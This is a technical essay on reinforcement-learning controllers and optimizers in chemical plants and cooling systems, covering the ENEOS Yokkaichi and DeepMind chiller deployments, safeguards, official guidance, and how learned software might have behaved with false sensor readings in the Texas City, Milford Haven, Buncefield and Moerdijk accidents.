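ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber from butadiene at its Yokkaichi plant. A distillation column separates the butadiene from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Waste heat from elsewhere in the plant heats the column, and steam makes up the shortfall. The supply of waste heat varies, and rain or a cold night also disturbs the column. Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady with as little steam as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes this routine, reporting on a 2026 conference talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura. Yokogawa, which makes the plant's control system and the learned controller, hosted the conference and sponsored the article.

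The controller uses reinforcement learning. According to a Japanese government record, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), its inputs include the feed to the column, temperatures and the amount of product. It outputs positions for two valves that an operator would otherwise set manually. Strictly, it is not a learned optimizer, which would write setpoints for ordinary control loops. No ordinary loop can correct its outputs before they reach the valves, but it can move only those two.

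Yokogawa and the plant's owner introduced the software in stages. Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the software learned on it by trial and error (Yokogawa, 2022). In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, says the training took about 30 trials. Engineers then ran the software on the plant's past data, including periods when problems had occurred, to see what it would have done. Because operators were controlling the column when those data were recorded, this check can show that a choice looks sensible, but not how the column would have responded to it.

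For the next six months the software only made recommendations. Operators reviewed each one and typed those they accepted into the DCS. The software then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reports that nobody had to take over and that all the product met its specification. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustment in those 840 hours. The run ended with a planned maintenance shutdown, and the software resumed operating afterwards. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023.

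The companies' main claim is that steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions fell by 40 per cent compared with manual control. A footnote in Yokogawa's (2023) announcement gives the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. The percentage saving across all the column's steam could therefore be smaller, and the announcement gives no tonnages. The companies also report stable control through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C.

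The 2023 announcement presents the model as robust because the same one could stay in use after plant modifications during a maintenance shutdown. This claim is harder to assess because, according to Yokogawa's later customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, a new version went into operation in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown that followed the trial. The announcement may refer to another shutdown, or to the same basic model with adjustments. A controller that engineers must revise after plant changes depends on someone telling them about those changes, and at Toledo nobody told the operators that a replacement gauge read differently.

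The evidence that the controller works is still fairly good. ENEOS has kept using it for more than four years, and a plant owner has little reason to keep software that results in bad butadiene. The evidence on how much it saves and how often operators have to help it is weaker. Both papers Yokogawa cites for the algorithm concern a simulated vinyl acetate plant.

Operators can stop the software and return to ordinary DCS operation, which plant staff present as a simple safeguard. But the staff also recall that neither the DCS nor advanced process control could automate the valves the software controls, so when it is off, someone has to adjust them by hand. During the 35-day trial, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to stop the software, because it was moving the valves in ways they would not have thought of.

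Yokogawa mentions planned responses to a malfunction of the AI system but does not describe them, so it is unclear what happens if the software loses a signal. The valves might hold their last positions, which is safe for a few minutes if the inflow stays steady, or move to preset ones.

### Cooling plants, with a published method

A better-documented system controlled chillers, the machines that make cold water for air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the equipment supplier Trane, describes live trials at two sites. Chillers are much less dangerous than a refinery, but this software writes setpoints for ordinary controllers, as a learned optimizer in a refinery would.

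Every five minutes the software takes in 50 measurements and chooses 12 actions, such as a water temperature or the number of pumps to run. It generates up to 100,000 combinations that obey fixed limits on the actions. Ten neural networks then predict the energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained readings would reach. For a reading with an upper limit, the software keeps a combination only if:

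average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the water must stay below 7 °C and the networks predict 6.8 °C on average. The software adds the spread of their predictions to that average, so it keeps the combination if the spread is 0.1 (a total of 6.9) and discards it if the spread is 0.4 (a total of 7.2). It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again penalising disagreement between the networks. About one time in twenty, it instead tries a promising but uncertain combination to learn from the result. The researchers retrained the networks every day.

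The developers measured the savings by alternating daily between the software and Trane's ordinary rule-based controller for three months at each site, and comparing hours with similar weather and demand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the savings as 9 per cent at a university and 13 per cent at a mixed-use building. The developers were testing their own product, but they published the method and the problems, which makes their figures easier to trust than Yokogawa's. The savings were largest in cool weather with low demand, and the researchers suggest this is because the software has fewer options when equipment runs near full capacity.

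Early versions of the model gave little weight to the actions it was supposed to choose between. The old controller had followed fixed rules, so its records contained few examples of other actions. The researchers eventually trained only on data from the software's own operation, though they had about ten times as much from the old controller. A refinery that has run steadily for years would have the same gap in its records, and its managers would be much less willing to let software experiment. This is a good reason to train in a simulator, as Yokogawa did.

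The survey classifies the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment. It also does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe that system's algorithm as similar to theirs. The label matters little for plant safety, because software that searches through a learned model's predictions can make the same mistakes whether or not it is called reinforcement learning.

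### Advice, direct control and agents

Some companies leave the decision with the operator. Evonik reported in its company magazine in November 2026 that its Oxeno business uses learned models in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. A dashboard displays recommendations for running the plant efficiently under current conditions. The company reports that the first applications, which included separating 1-butene from similar molecules, used about 6 per cent less steam per unit of product.

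The saving comes partly from narrower margins. Operators often purify a product more than necessary to be sure of meeting its specification, and they can use the model to see how much of this extra purification they can give up. Purity and safety margins are different, but the same equipment may provide both. A column with less spare capacity, for example, may reach its limits sooner in an upset.

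The oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks took the opposite approach. The three ministries' 2021 record describes a system that predicts product properties and flows from past plant data and sends operating values straight to the plant. One of its goals was to nearly eliminate alarms caused by everyday disturbances. If it achieves this, operators will be interrupted less often, but they will also see fewer signs of how much the software is correcting to keep the plant steady.

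In 2026 vendors began to offer agents, software that pursues a task through a series of its own decisions, to handle abnormal situations. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) is a vendor announcement of a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates. Honeywell claims that its agents detect and resolve problems on the operator's behalf and help less experienced staff run a plant as well as veterans. Its process automation chief speaks of bringing autonomous control rooms "into production", but Borouge is still assessing whether to use the system more widely. The announcement mentions potential gains in efficiency and reliability but gives no measured results.

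In September the Texas company ControlRooms launched a more modest product. Its four agents look for unusual patterns across thousands of instruments and help staff troubleshoot, according to *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, another vendor release, published by Chemical Online. Vyas and Mercangöz tested their language-model agents as plant supervisors only in simulation.

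### When these systems run

The Yokkaichi controller works while the column is in continuous production. It copes with rain, cold and changes in the feed, but neither company credits it with starting the column up or shutting it down. The chiller software ran during normal cooling, and Evonik's models advise during normal production. Most of the accidents happened in other phases:

| Phase | Accidents | Learned systems described here |
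|---|---|---|
| Steady production | None | Yokkaichi, the two chiller plants, Evonik's advice |
| Filling a tank | Buncefield, Puerto Rico, Tank 731 | None |
| Start-up | Texas City, Moerdijk | None |
| Upset | Milford Haven, Toledo | Honeywell's proof of concept |

Years of good results in steady production therefore provide little evidence about the conditions in which these accidents happened. Honeywell's project is the exception, because it would bring learned software into upsets, when instruments are least reliable and past data are scarcest. Upsets are also when operators most need help, and leaving upsets entirely to people has a poor record. At Toledo, a flood of alarms overwhelmed the operators.

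### The usual guards

The simplest safeguard is a limit on what the software can command. Sakura describes rule-based limits at Yokkaichi. One of the chiller plants restricted the water temperature setpoint to between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C), and 59 constraints in all applied to the software's actions.

Limits on actions are easy to enforce because the computer can check each command before sending it, but limits on how the plant responds are harder because they depend on a prediction. Luo and colleagues write that they could not guarantee the plant would stay within those limits, and the ordinary controller also broke some of them. The limits were also difficult to write down, because building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list them all. Some of the limits they supplied conflicted, leaving no permitted action.

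The system from ENEOS and Preferred Networks is also supposed to output a warning when the plant moves outside the range of conditions it was trained on. The developers said they aimed to limit how often it mistakes unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones, which is more dangerous than the opposite error.

Engineers can also use a watchdog timer to detect a frozen computer or a broken connection. The optimizer sends a regular signal, and if the signal stops for longer than a set time, the DCS ignores the optimizer and returns to ordinary control. For software that acts every five minutes, a ten-minute timer would allow one missed message. The timer detects only missing signals, so it won't trip if the optimizer sends bad setpoints on schedule.

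In the chiller plants, ordinary control was the default, and the software took over only when an operator turned a switch. Ordinary control resumed automatically if the software broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action, and staff could disable the software at any time. Ordinary control was also fully automatic, so nobody had to start adjusting valves after a switch back. If a measurement was missing, the software could fill a short gap with an earlier value, which kept control running but meant that the software was temporarily acting on old information.

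The last guard is keeping the model separate from the safety instrumented system. At Yokkaichi the existing alarms, interlocks and other safety functions stayed in place, and Sakura's principle was that the model was "never the only safety barrier". This rule is right, and it is the minimum for most of these accidents. The debutaniser at Milford Haven had no independent shutdown, and at Buncefield the switch was separate but disabled. All these guards also depend to some degree on instruments, so they might not catch a false reading.

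### What official guidance asks for

In voluntary guidance from 2025, CISA and its partners advise companies to check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. Sakura similarly advises leaving ordinary control loops alone where they already work well. The agencies recommend testing away from the live plant first, setting safe operating bounds, and defining thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. They also want companies to cover the AI system's new ways of failing in their existing safety procedures.

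The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop", and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The Yokkaichi controller met this standard during the six months when it only gave advice and operators entered every command. It probably doesn't now, because it acts without waiting for operators' approval, although they monitor it and can stop it. The agencies ask for intervention points but don't specify whether a stop button is enough.

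The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". That rule would be hard to apply in a control room, because an operating decision can become a safety decision without anyone noticing. At Toledo, for example, sending naphtha to the bypassed gas plant began as a way to keep another unit running.

For security, the agencies also prefer plants to send data out to an AI system without giving it standing access to the control network. That works for a dashboard like Evonik's, but software that writes setpoints from outside the network needs access to it. A company that wants direct control therefore has to run the software inside the plant's network or accept the extra risk.

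Japan's guidelines are more specific about what developers should demonstrate. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency, they divide quality into "quality in use", "external quality" and "internal quality". In the Yokkaichi assessment, the quality in use is that the software never causes operating conditions beyond what the equipment can safely take, and the matching external quality is a limit on the software's output. The agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* summarises a revision that clarified how this assessment relates to HAZOP and other established hazard studies.

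Managers from Yokogawa and the Yokkaichi plant's owner had served together on the committee that drafted the AI reliability guidelines for Japan's economy ministry, which also subsidised the trial. Their experience probably made the guidelines more practical, but because of these ties the trial is not an independent test of them.

### What an empty incident record shows

None of the companies or researchers described here reports an accident or near miss caused by learned software. The evidence for Yokkaichi is Sakura's statement that the controller has run for more than four years without model-related problems.

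Four years is a short time to look for rare failures. If failures occur at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt). For t = 4, that chance is 5 per cent when r is about 0.75, or one failure every 16 months. Four years without a failure therefore rule out, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, only a controller that fails more often than that. A controller exactly at HSE's limit for ordinary control systems, one dangerous failure in about 11 years, would have a 70 per cent chance of running for four years without one. Showing with the same confidence that a controller was better than the limit would take about 34 failure-free years, on one plant or in total across several similar ones. The two chiller trials together add only about three months of learned control.

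The claim's phrase "model-related problems" need not cover a stuck valve, a bad sensor or a confused handover, and most of the failures at Milford Haven and Buncefield were of those kinds. Small failures can also go unrecorded, as some of the gauge failures at Buncefield did. Luo and colleagues give the most open account of a learned controller, and they also report the most trouble, including broken constraints, software fixes and occasions when their system lost control of the plant to the fallback. Yokogawa's controller may have had fewer problems, but the company's announcements would look much the same either way.

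An optimizer could also contribute to an accident without anyone blaming it. If it had raised the level in a vessel, leaving less spare volume, before a level sensor stuck, investigators would find the faulty sensor first. They would then need to know who had last changed the setpoint and why. CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI's decisions under an identity separate from any human user's. Without such logs, investigators might not be able to tell whether an operator or the optimizer had raised the level.

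## What a learned optimizer would do with a false reading

No learned optimizer was running the failed equipment at Texas City, Milford Haven or Buncefield, but investigators recovered enough of the readings to work out what one would probably have done. At Texas City, even an ordinary controller would probably have taken the right action despite a badly wrong reading. At Milford Haven, the controller was already sending the strongest command it could, and at Buncefield, the false reading indicated that the tank still had room.

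### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) shows that liquid flowed in for about three hours while little or none flowed out. The level transmitter covered only the bottom few metres. Its reading fell gradually from 97 per cent at 09:51 to 78 per cent at 13:04, while the true level rose to 48 metres. The transmitter worked by buoyancy, so once liquid had covered it, the reading fell as the liquid warmed and became less dense. Soon afterwards liquid overflowed from the top of the tower, and the vapour it gave off exploded.

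The start-up procedure called for the level controller to be in automatic, with a setpoint of 50 per cent, but the board operator kept the outlet valve shut by hand. In automatic, the controller would have computed an error of 47 points at the start and 28 points at 13:04. The reading was wrong, and it was falling while the level rose, but it stayed above the setpoint, so the controller would have kept opening the valve. Under the vessel's control rule, with illustrative values of K = 1 and T = 30 minutes, a valve closed at the start would have moved to 47 per cent open at once and opened fully in less than 40 minutes.

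The valve could probably have let out enough liquid. At about 13:04, when it was 70 per cent open, about 182 cubic metres an hour flowed out, well above the feed of about 136. But the weight of liquid in the nearly full tower increased that flow. At 09:40, when the tower held much less liquid, the same opening let out only about 80 cubic metres an hour. The level would therefore probably have risen for a while before the outflow caught up with the feed.

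The main objection is that the operator closed the valve on purpose, because he believed he had been told not to send the tower's heavy product to storage. The outside operators thought the instruction was about the light product. He would probably have overridden an automatic controller, and an optimizer given his version of the instruction as a constraint would also have kept the valve shut.

Operators also had a reason to distrust automatic control of the level at 50 per cent. The level often swung sharply during start-ups, and if the tower ran empty, the loss of flow could damage the furnace that heated its contents. A trip protected the furnace against low flow, so running the level too low would probably have interrupted the start-up rather than damaged the furnace.

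The timing of the outflow mattered too. When hot liquid began to leave at 12:59, it passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The tower's contents heated rapidly and expanded, so the level kept rising even after more liquid was leaving than entering. An optimizer that opened the valve only then would have repeated what the operator did. By then, the safer response was to cut the feed and the heat.

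An optimizer above the level controller could have helped or done harm, depending on the setpoint it chose. At a setpoint of 50 per cent, the controller would have opened the valve in response to the false reading. If the optimizer had chosen 97 per cent, close to the reading operators usually aimed for during start-ups, the controller would have kept the valve shut because the same falling reading was below the setpoint.

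A mass balance would have exposed the problem even though the outlet flow meter was wrong. At 10:10 the meters showed about 132 cubic metres an hour entering and 27 leaving, although the outlet valve was shut. The difference of 105 should have raised the level quickly, but the level reading was falling. The operator expected some liquid to go into the pipes and heat exchangers, not knowing that the night shift had already filled them. Filling them could have explained a few minutes of imbalance, but not three hours. The CSB found that the inflow and outflow were on different screens and that the control system did not calculate the balance.

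An automatic cut-off triggered by the existing transmitter's high-level alarm, set at 72 per cent, would have stopped the feed, because the reading stayed above that level. But operators had filled past the alarm level 65 times in 19 start-ups, including the last one, so they would probably have found a way round the cut-off. A separate sensor higher up would have interfered less with their usual practice.

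### Milford Haven and Buncefield

At Milford Haven, the signal to the shut valve was already at 100 per cent. An optimizer could still have reduced the feed, but whether it did would have depended on its rules. Because the level reading was steady at 79 per cent and the flow meter showed liquid leaving, software designed to maximize throughput might have held the feed steady or raised it.

A limit on how long the valve signal could stay at 100 per cent would probably have produced a better result, because the optimizer would have had to cut the feed to stay within the limit.

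The software would also have had the reading from the splitter, the next vessel along, without needing to find the right screen. A model that predicted the splitter's level from the flow into it would have been badly wrong for four hours. But this would have helped only if the designers had made the optimizer act on large prediction errors. Otherwise the optimizer could have kept using the false flow reading to choose the feed.

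At Buncefield, the stuck gauge showed that the tank had room for roughly 200 cubic metres more fuel before it reached the first fixed alarm level. The reading was the same at 05:53, when the tank was overflowing and the pipeline's controllers raised the flow. An optimizer at the depot that had only the gauge to go on could have treated the tank as able to take more fuel. An optimizer at the pipeline's control centre, without any tank reading, would have had no more reason than the human controllers to limit the flow.

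Supervisors could not easily have checked the gauge against the pipeline flow. The Competent Authority notes that they could in theory estimate the flow from how fast a tank was filling, but this estimate depended on the same gauge, so a stuck reading would have implied that no petrol was arriving. Even with a working gauge, the estimate was harder because tanks could fill from a pipeline while supplying road tankers, and several could fill at once.

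Software that received the pipeline flow, the tank level and the flow to the tankers could have caught the mismatch, but the companies would have had to share the data.

### A tank with a stuck gauge

A smaller example shows how an optimizer can make a false reading more dangerous. A tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and 5 metres of free height, so it has room for another 50 cubic metres. Each hour, 60 cubic metres flow in and 54 flow out. The level gauge sticks at the setpoint, so the level controller does not move the outlet valve.

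The tank gains 6 cubic metres an hour and overflows after 50 ÷ 6 hours, or 8 hours 20 minutes. If an optimizer reads a steady level and adds 24 cubic metres an hour to the inflow to raise throughput, the net gain becomes 30 cubic metres an hour and the tank overflows after 50 ÷ 30 hours, or 1 hour 40 minutes. The 40 per cent rise in inflow cuts the time available by 80 per cent because that time depends on the difference between inflow and outflow.

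If the optimizer waits four hours before adding the extra flow, 24 cubic metres of the room will already have filled. The remaining 26 will then fill in 52 minutes, instead of the 4 hours 20 minutes they would have taken at the old rate.

Flow meters on both pipes could reveal the fault, but the check has to allow for their errors. Suppose each meter may be wrong by up to 2 per cent, and engineers allow another cubic metre for small movements of the gauge. The software sounds an alarm when:

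metered gain − gain shown by the gauge > 2% × (total metered in + total metered out) + 1 m³

With accurate meters and the original flows, the unexplained gain grows by 6 cubic metres an hour and the allowance for meter error by 2.28. The gap between them reaches 1 cubic metre after about 16 minutes. In the worst case, the inlet meter reads 2 per cent low and the outlet meter 2 per cent high, so the apparent gain is 3.72 cubic metres an hour and detection takes about 42 minutes.

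| | Original inflow | After the optimizer's change |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 60 m³ an hour | 84 m³ an hour |
| Outflow | 54 m³ an hour | 54 m³ an hour |
| Net gain | 6 m³ an hour | 30 m³ an hour |
| Time to overflow | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 40 min |
| Time for the balance to detect the fault | 16 to 42 min | 2 to 3 min |

The balance detects the fault long before the overflow in both cases, but it works less well when the tank fills slowly. With 60 cubic metres an hour entering and 57 leaving, meter errors could shrink the apparent gain from 3 to 0.7, well within the allowance. The tank would then overflow after nearly 17 hours without an alarm. Waiting longer would not help if the meters kept the same errors, because the allowance would grow faster than the unexplained gain.

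A false outlet meter causes a different problem, because it can agree with a stuck level gauge. Suppose 60 enters the tank and 54 leaves, but the outlet meter reads 60 and the level gauge is stuck. The balance around the tank then looks perfect, as it did around the debutaniser at Milford Haven.

If the outlet feeds a second tank with a steady level and an accurate outlet meter reading 54 cubic metres an hour, a balance around both tanks shows 60 entering and 54 leaving, which reveals the missing 6. The false meter is on a pipe between the tanks, so the balance doesn't use its reading.

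This wider balance cannot locate the fault, because a leak between the suspect meter and the second tank could produce the same readings even with every instrument working. A false meter and a leak are both good reasons to stop adding feed. A wider boundary also tends to cross more pipes, each with its own meter error, so a balance around a whole unit may miss imbalances that a balance around one tank would catch.

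Designers can give an optimizer the result of a balance directly. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) does this in a simulated reactor, where an agent proposes setpoints for temperature, level and inflow to keep the process safe after a fault. Its inputs include the valves' actual positions and the mass-balance residual, the amount the balance does not account for. This design is sensible if someone has checked which meters the residual depends on.

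### How training can build the flaw in

An optimizer can also learn bad habits from the people it replaces. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains process controllers on historical plant data, treating the data as expert demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal that would explain the recorded actions and trains a controller to achieve it. If the operators ran the plant well, this saves engineers from having to write the goal down, which is difficult.

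The demonstrations at Texas City were poor. The CSB examined computer records of 19 start-ups between April 2000 and March 2005, the last of which ended in the explosion. The tower's liquid level rose beyond the transmitter's range in 15 start-ups and stayed there for more than an hour in eight. The tower spent more than 50 hours above its high-level alarm and about five below its low-level alarm. In most start-ups, operators heated the tower at more than twice the permitted rate.

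The software would probably have learned from this record that a low level caused problems and a high one was harmless. The operators acted on the same view, and 18 start-ups without an explosion seemed to support it. The record could not correct the mistake because the transmitter had a maximum reading, so the data could not distinguish 4 metres of liquid from 40.

Preparing the training data might have revealed the deviations, which would have been more useful than the optimizer itself. Managers had access to these records, but engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of the deviations. Someone selecting good start-ups for training would have found only one that kept both the level within the transmitter's range and the pressure within its alarm limits.

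Faulty instruments can spoil the training data in another way. At Buncefield, an engineer who used the defect log to select fault-free data would have kept all 14 periods when the gauge was stuck, because none was logged. A model trained on that data could have learned that a flat reading during filling was normal, since none of the periods before the accident had ended in an overflow.

Random sensor errors can also disrupt learning. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025) trained software to stabilise a simulated chaotic system using 64 sensors. The software succeeded with up to 5 per cent noise, but learning deteriorated badly at 10 per cent and above. Such software estimates the future reward from each action in each state, and updates each estimate using its estimate for the next state. If false readings cause it to misidentify those states, the errors carry over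 from one update to the next and bias the estimates.

The score used in training can do similar harm. Suppose the tank in the example is 10 metres high, with a level setpoint of 50 per cent, and an optimizer receives this score after an hour:

score = inflow − 2 × (distance of the level from its setpoint, in percentage points)

With a working gauge, the original inflow of 60 raises the level by 6 points and incurs a penalty of 12, so it scores 60 − 12 = 48. An inflow of 84 raises the level by 30 points and scores 84 − 60 = 24, so the lower inflow scores higher. With the gauge stuck at 50 per cent, the penalties disappear, the scores become 60 and 84, and the more dangerous inflow scores higher.

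A conventional optimizer with this score would make the same mistake, but in a learned one the mistake can become part of a policy that engineers cannot easily inspect. On a real plant, the score usually has to come from the instruments. Training in a simulator can remedy this, because the simulator's designers know the true level. They can give the optimizer stuck or drifting readings while scoring it on the tank's actual contents, and so train it to be cautious when its readings conflict.

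### Experiments with false sensors

The clearest experiment on a stuck sensor, in *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), used a simulated robot arm. Researchers froze the reading from one joint at −1.5 radians without changing the arm's mechanics. In a separate test, they left the sensors alone and made another joint overshoot every command by 0.05 radians, as if its gears were slipping.

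Scores closer to zero were better. When one algorithm kept what it had learned before the fault, it scored about −3 with the slipping joint and −48 with the frozen sensor. Further training improved the frozen-sensor score only to about −23, whether or not the software kept its earlier learning. The two faults may not have been equally severe, so the gap does not prove that false readings are always worse than mechanical faults. But the software could not make full use of the arm in the frozen-sensor test, even though the arm itself still worked.

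A second algorithm did best with the frozen sensor when the researchers discarded its learned policy and trained a new one. This is practical for a simulated arm, but on a live refinery tower the software would have to learn by making mistakes while its gauge was wrong.

A reading that isn't frozen can still cause trouble if it has a constant error. *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025) tested learned software that turned a simulated satellite whose gyroscope, which measures rotation, was faulty. The software coped with random noise but performed badly when the gyroscope had a constant error that changed from one training run to the next. The researchers attribute this to too few training runs, which exposed the software to too few different errors. When the gyroscope drifted slowly, performance depended on the size of the drift.

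Good results with random sensor noise may be a poor guide to how a controller will cope with a stuck gauge. *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control* (2020) found that learned controllers were more robust to this noise than a controller that used a model to search ahead for the best action. The learned controllers drew on many measurements, and random errors tend to cancel out in an average. A gauge stuck at 50 per cent gives the same wrong value every time, so averaging its readings doesn't remove the error.

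Some researchers put a separate layer between the sensors and the controller. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (O'Neill, 2021) describes a building heating and cooling system in which one learned component proposes possible temperatures, another selects the most credible one, and the controller uses that instead of the raw reading. In experiments with several kinds of sensor fault, this significantly reduced the number of times the building's temperature went outside its limits.

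Simpler filters catch only obvious faults. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (2026) simulates a ventilation controller that rejects gas readings below 380 or above 5,000 parts per million, and any jump of more than 800 from the last valid reading. If it has no estimate, it uses the number of people in the room instead. Similar checks on liquid level would have let through the false readings at Texas City, where the reading stayed within its range and drifted slowly, and at Milford Haven and Buncefield, where it barely moved.

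Learned models perform better when missing readings are marked as missing. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) hid recent sensor readings from a learned model of a treatment plant in 64 test periods. A short loss of one sensor increased the error in predicted ammonium by 2.2 per cent. In the longest loss, which affected several sensors, the largest increase was 9.6 per cent, for nitrate. Those increases are modest, so it may be safer to mark a false reading as missing than to let the software keep using it, provided that a person or a system suspects the reading first.

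Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, and much of it from machines unlike a refinery. Even in building control, where experiments are relatively safe, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review that found only 11 per cent of studies had applied their software in real buildings. Software trained in a simulator can still be useful. The same review describes a controller that learned on a simplified model and then improved temperature control in a real building by 68 per cent over the best rule-based alternative, without using more energy. That test measured comfort and energy use during a cooling season, so it offers little evidence about how the controller would handle a stuck sensor.

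### Software that looks for faults

Learned software may be more valuable for finding false readings than for choosing setpoints. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) explains that most advanced detectors train on fault-free data until they can reproduce the plant's normal readings. They raise an alarm when the actual readings differ from the reproduced ones by more than a threshold. Another approach predicts each reading from all the others.

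The case for such a detector is strong. It could learn the tank's mass balance from a recent history of flows and levels, along with many relations that no engineer had written down. It doesn't need examples of every possible fault, and it can check all the instruments every few minutes, even when operators are busy with an alarm flood. At Milford Haven, it could have compared the debutaniser's outflow with the splitter's level.

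Researchers usually test these detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) describes a version with 52 variables and 21 faults. It defines the detection rate as the percentage of faulty samples that a method flags, and the false alarm rate as the percentage of normal samples it flags.

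*Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) describes a fault detector that learns which variables influence one another. It achieved an F1 score of 0.896, the highest of the methods compared. F1 combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of faulty samples caught. For example, a detector would score about 0.9 if 95 per cent of its alarms were genuine and it caught 85 per cent of the faulty samples. The paper also reports few false alarms and better detection of difficult faults, including a sticking valve.

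However, the F1 score can be misleading on this benchmark. In the standard test files, a fault begins after eight hours of a 48-hour run, so five sixths of the samples are faulty. A detector that always sounded its alarm would catch every faulty sample and be right five sixths of the time, which gives an F1 score of 0.91. The low false alarm rate is therefore better evidence for the graph autoencoder than its F1 score.

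Other results are weaker. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) tested a detector on 20 faults and measured how often it gave a faulty sample a higher anomaly score than a normal one. Guessing would give 0.5. The detector averaged about 0.77, but only 0.519 for fault 15, a sticking valve. Most studies leave out this fault and two others because researchers widely regard them as undetectable. Studies also differ in how they divide the data and measure success, so it is hard to tell how much better the graph autoencoder is.

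The result for fault 15 may be too pessimistic for Milford Haven. A sticking valve is hard to detect if it barely changes the other readings, but the shut valve at Milford Haven left the next vessel empty for more than four hours. A more basic limitation is that the benchmark's faults with known causes are all process changes, random variations or sticking valves. None is a false sensor reading, although five other faults have no identified cause. A detector could therefore do well on the benchmark without showing that it can find a stuck level gauge.

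Even a low false alarm rate can be too high for a control room. The benchmark takes a sample every three minutes, or 480 a day, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about five false alarms a day, or 34 a week. Buncefield's gauge stuck about once a week, so supervisors would have received some 34 false alarms for every true one, and might soon have treated the detector as they treated the gauge.

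Engineers could require three suspicious samples in a row before sounding an alarm. If false alarms occurred independently, this would cut them to one in a million checks, or about one every six years, while delaying a true alarm by only six minutes. But false alarms often come in runs, because one unusual condition can affect many samples. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), a study of a drinking-water plant, notes that switching between production and cleaning the filters changes the range of valid sensor readings. A detector trained mostly on production data could raise false alarms throughout each cleaning.

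Start-ups and upsets create the same difficulty and provide less data to learn from. At Texas City, a detector trained on the 18 earlier start-ups would have classed an overfilled tower as normal. At Milford Haven, software trained on steady running would probably have flagged the empty splitter, but after a morning of power dips and stopped pumps it would have flagged much of the rest of the unit too. For checking a level gauge on a single vessel, a mass balance written by an engineer is easier to test than a learned detector, and it stays valid during a start-up if the meters cover every flow.

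## Who is in charge when the optimizer steps back

Even when a reading is accurate, it may be unclear who should act on it, or when. No gauge or valve had stuck when a reactor exploded during a start-up at Shell's Moerdijk plant on 3 June 2014. *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, which Leveson based on the Dutch Safety Board's report, found that no physical safeguard failed until the vessels burst.

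### The start-up at Moerdijk

The unit was part of a plant that made raw materials for plastics. Its two reactors held catalyst pellets, which the staff replaced every three or four years. After each replacement, operators had to soak the pellets in ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, and then heat them. Nitrogen flowed in with the liquid to spread it evenly. The panel operator, who ran the unit from the control room, and the production team leader knew the unit well in normal production, but neither had started it up after a catalyst change.

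| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The panel operator starts circulating ethylbenzene |
| 20:56 | He starts heating it |
| 21:00 | The flow to the second reactor becomes unstable, and the temperature seems to be rising too slowly |
| 21:28 | He adds more heat |
| 22:16 | The protection system closes the vent to the flare |
| 22:47 | The pressure starts to climb steeply from its normal 7 bar |
| 22:48:03 | High-temperature alarms sound |
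| 22:48:26 | The second reactor explodes, and a separation vessel follows 20 seconds later |

Nitrogen was flowing at 240 kilograms an hour, about half the design figure of 475, and Shell later calculated that the unit needed about 1,700. Liquid flow to the second reactor also fell almost to zero twice in the last hour. Patches of catalyst pellets dried out, and the ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst there. With no liquid to carry the heat away, the pellets became hot enough to start a second reaction, which gave off gas. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to reveal these hot spots.

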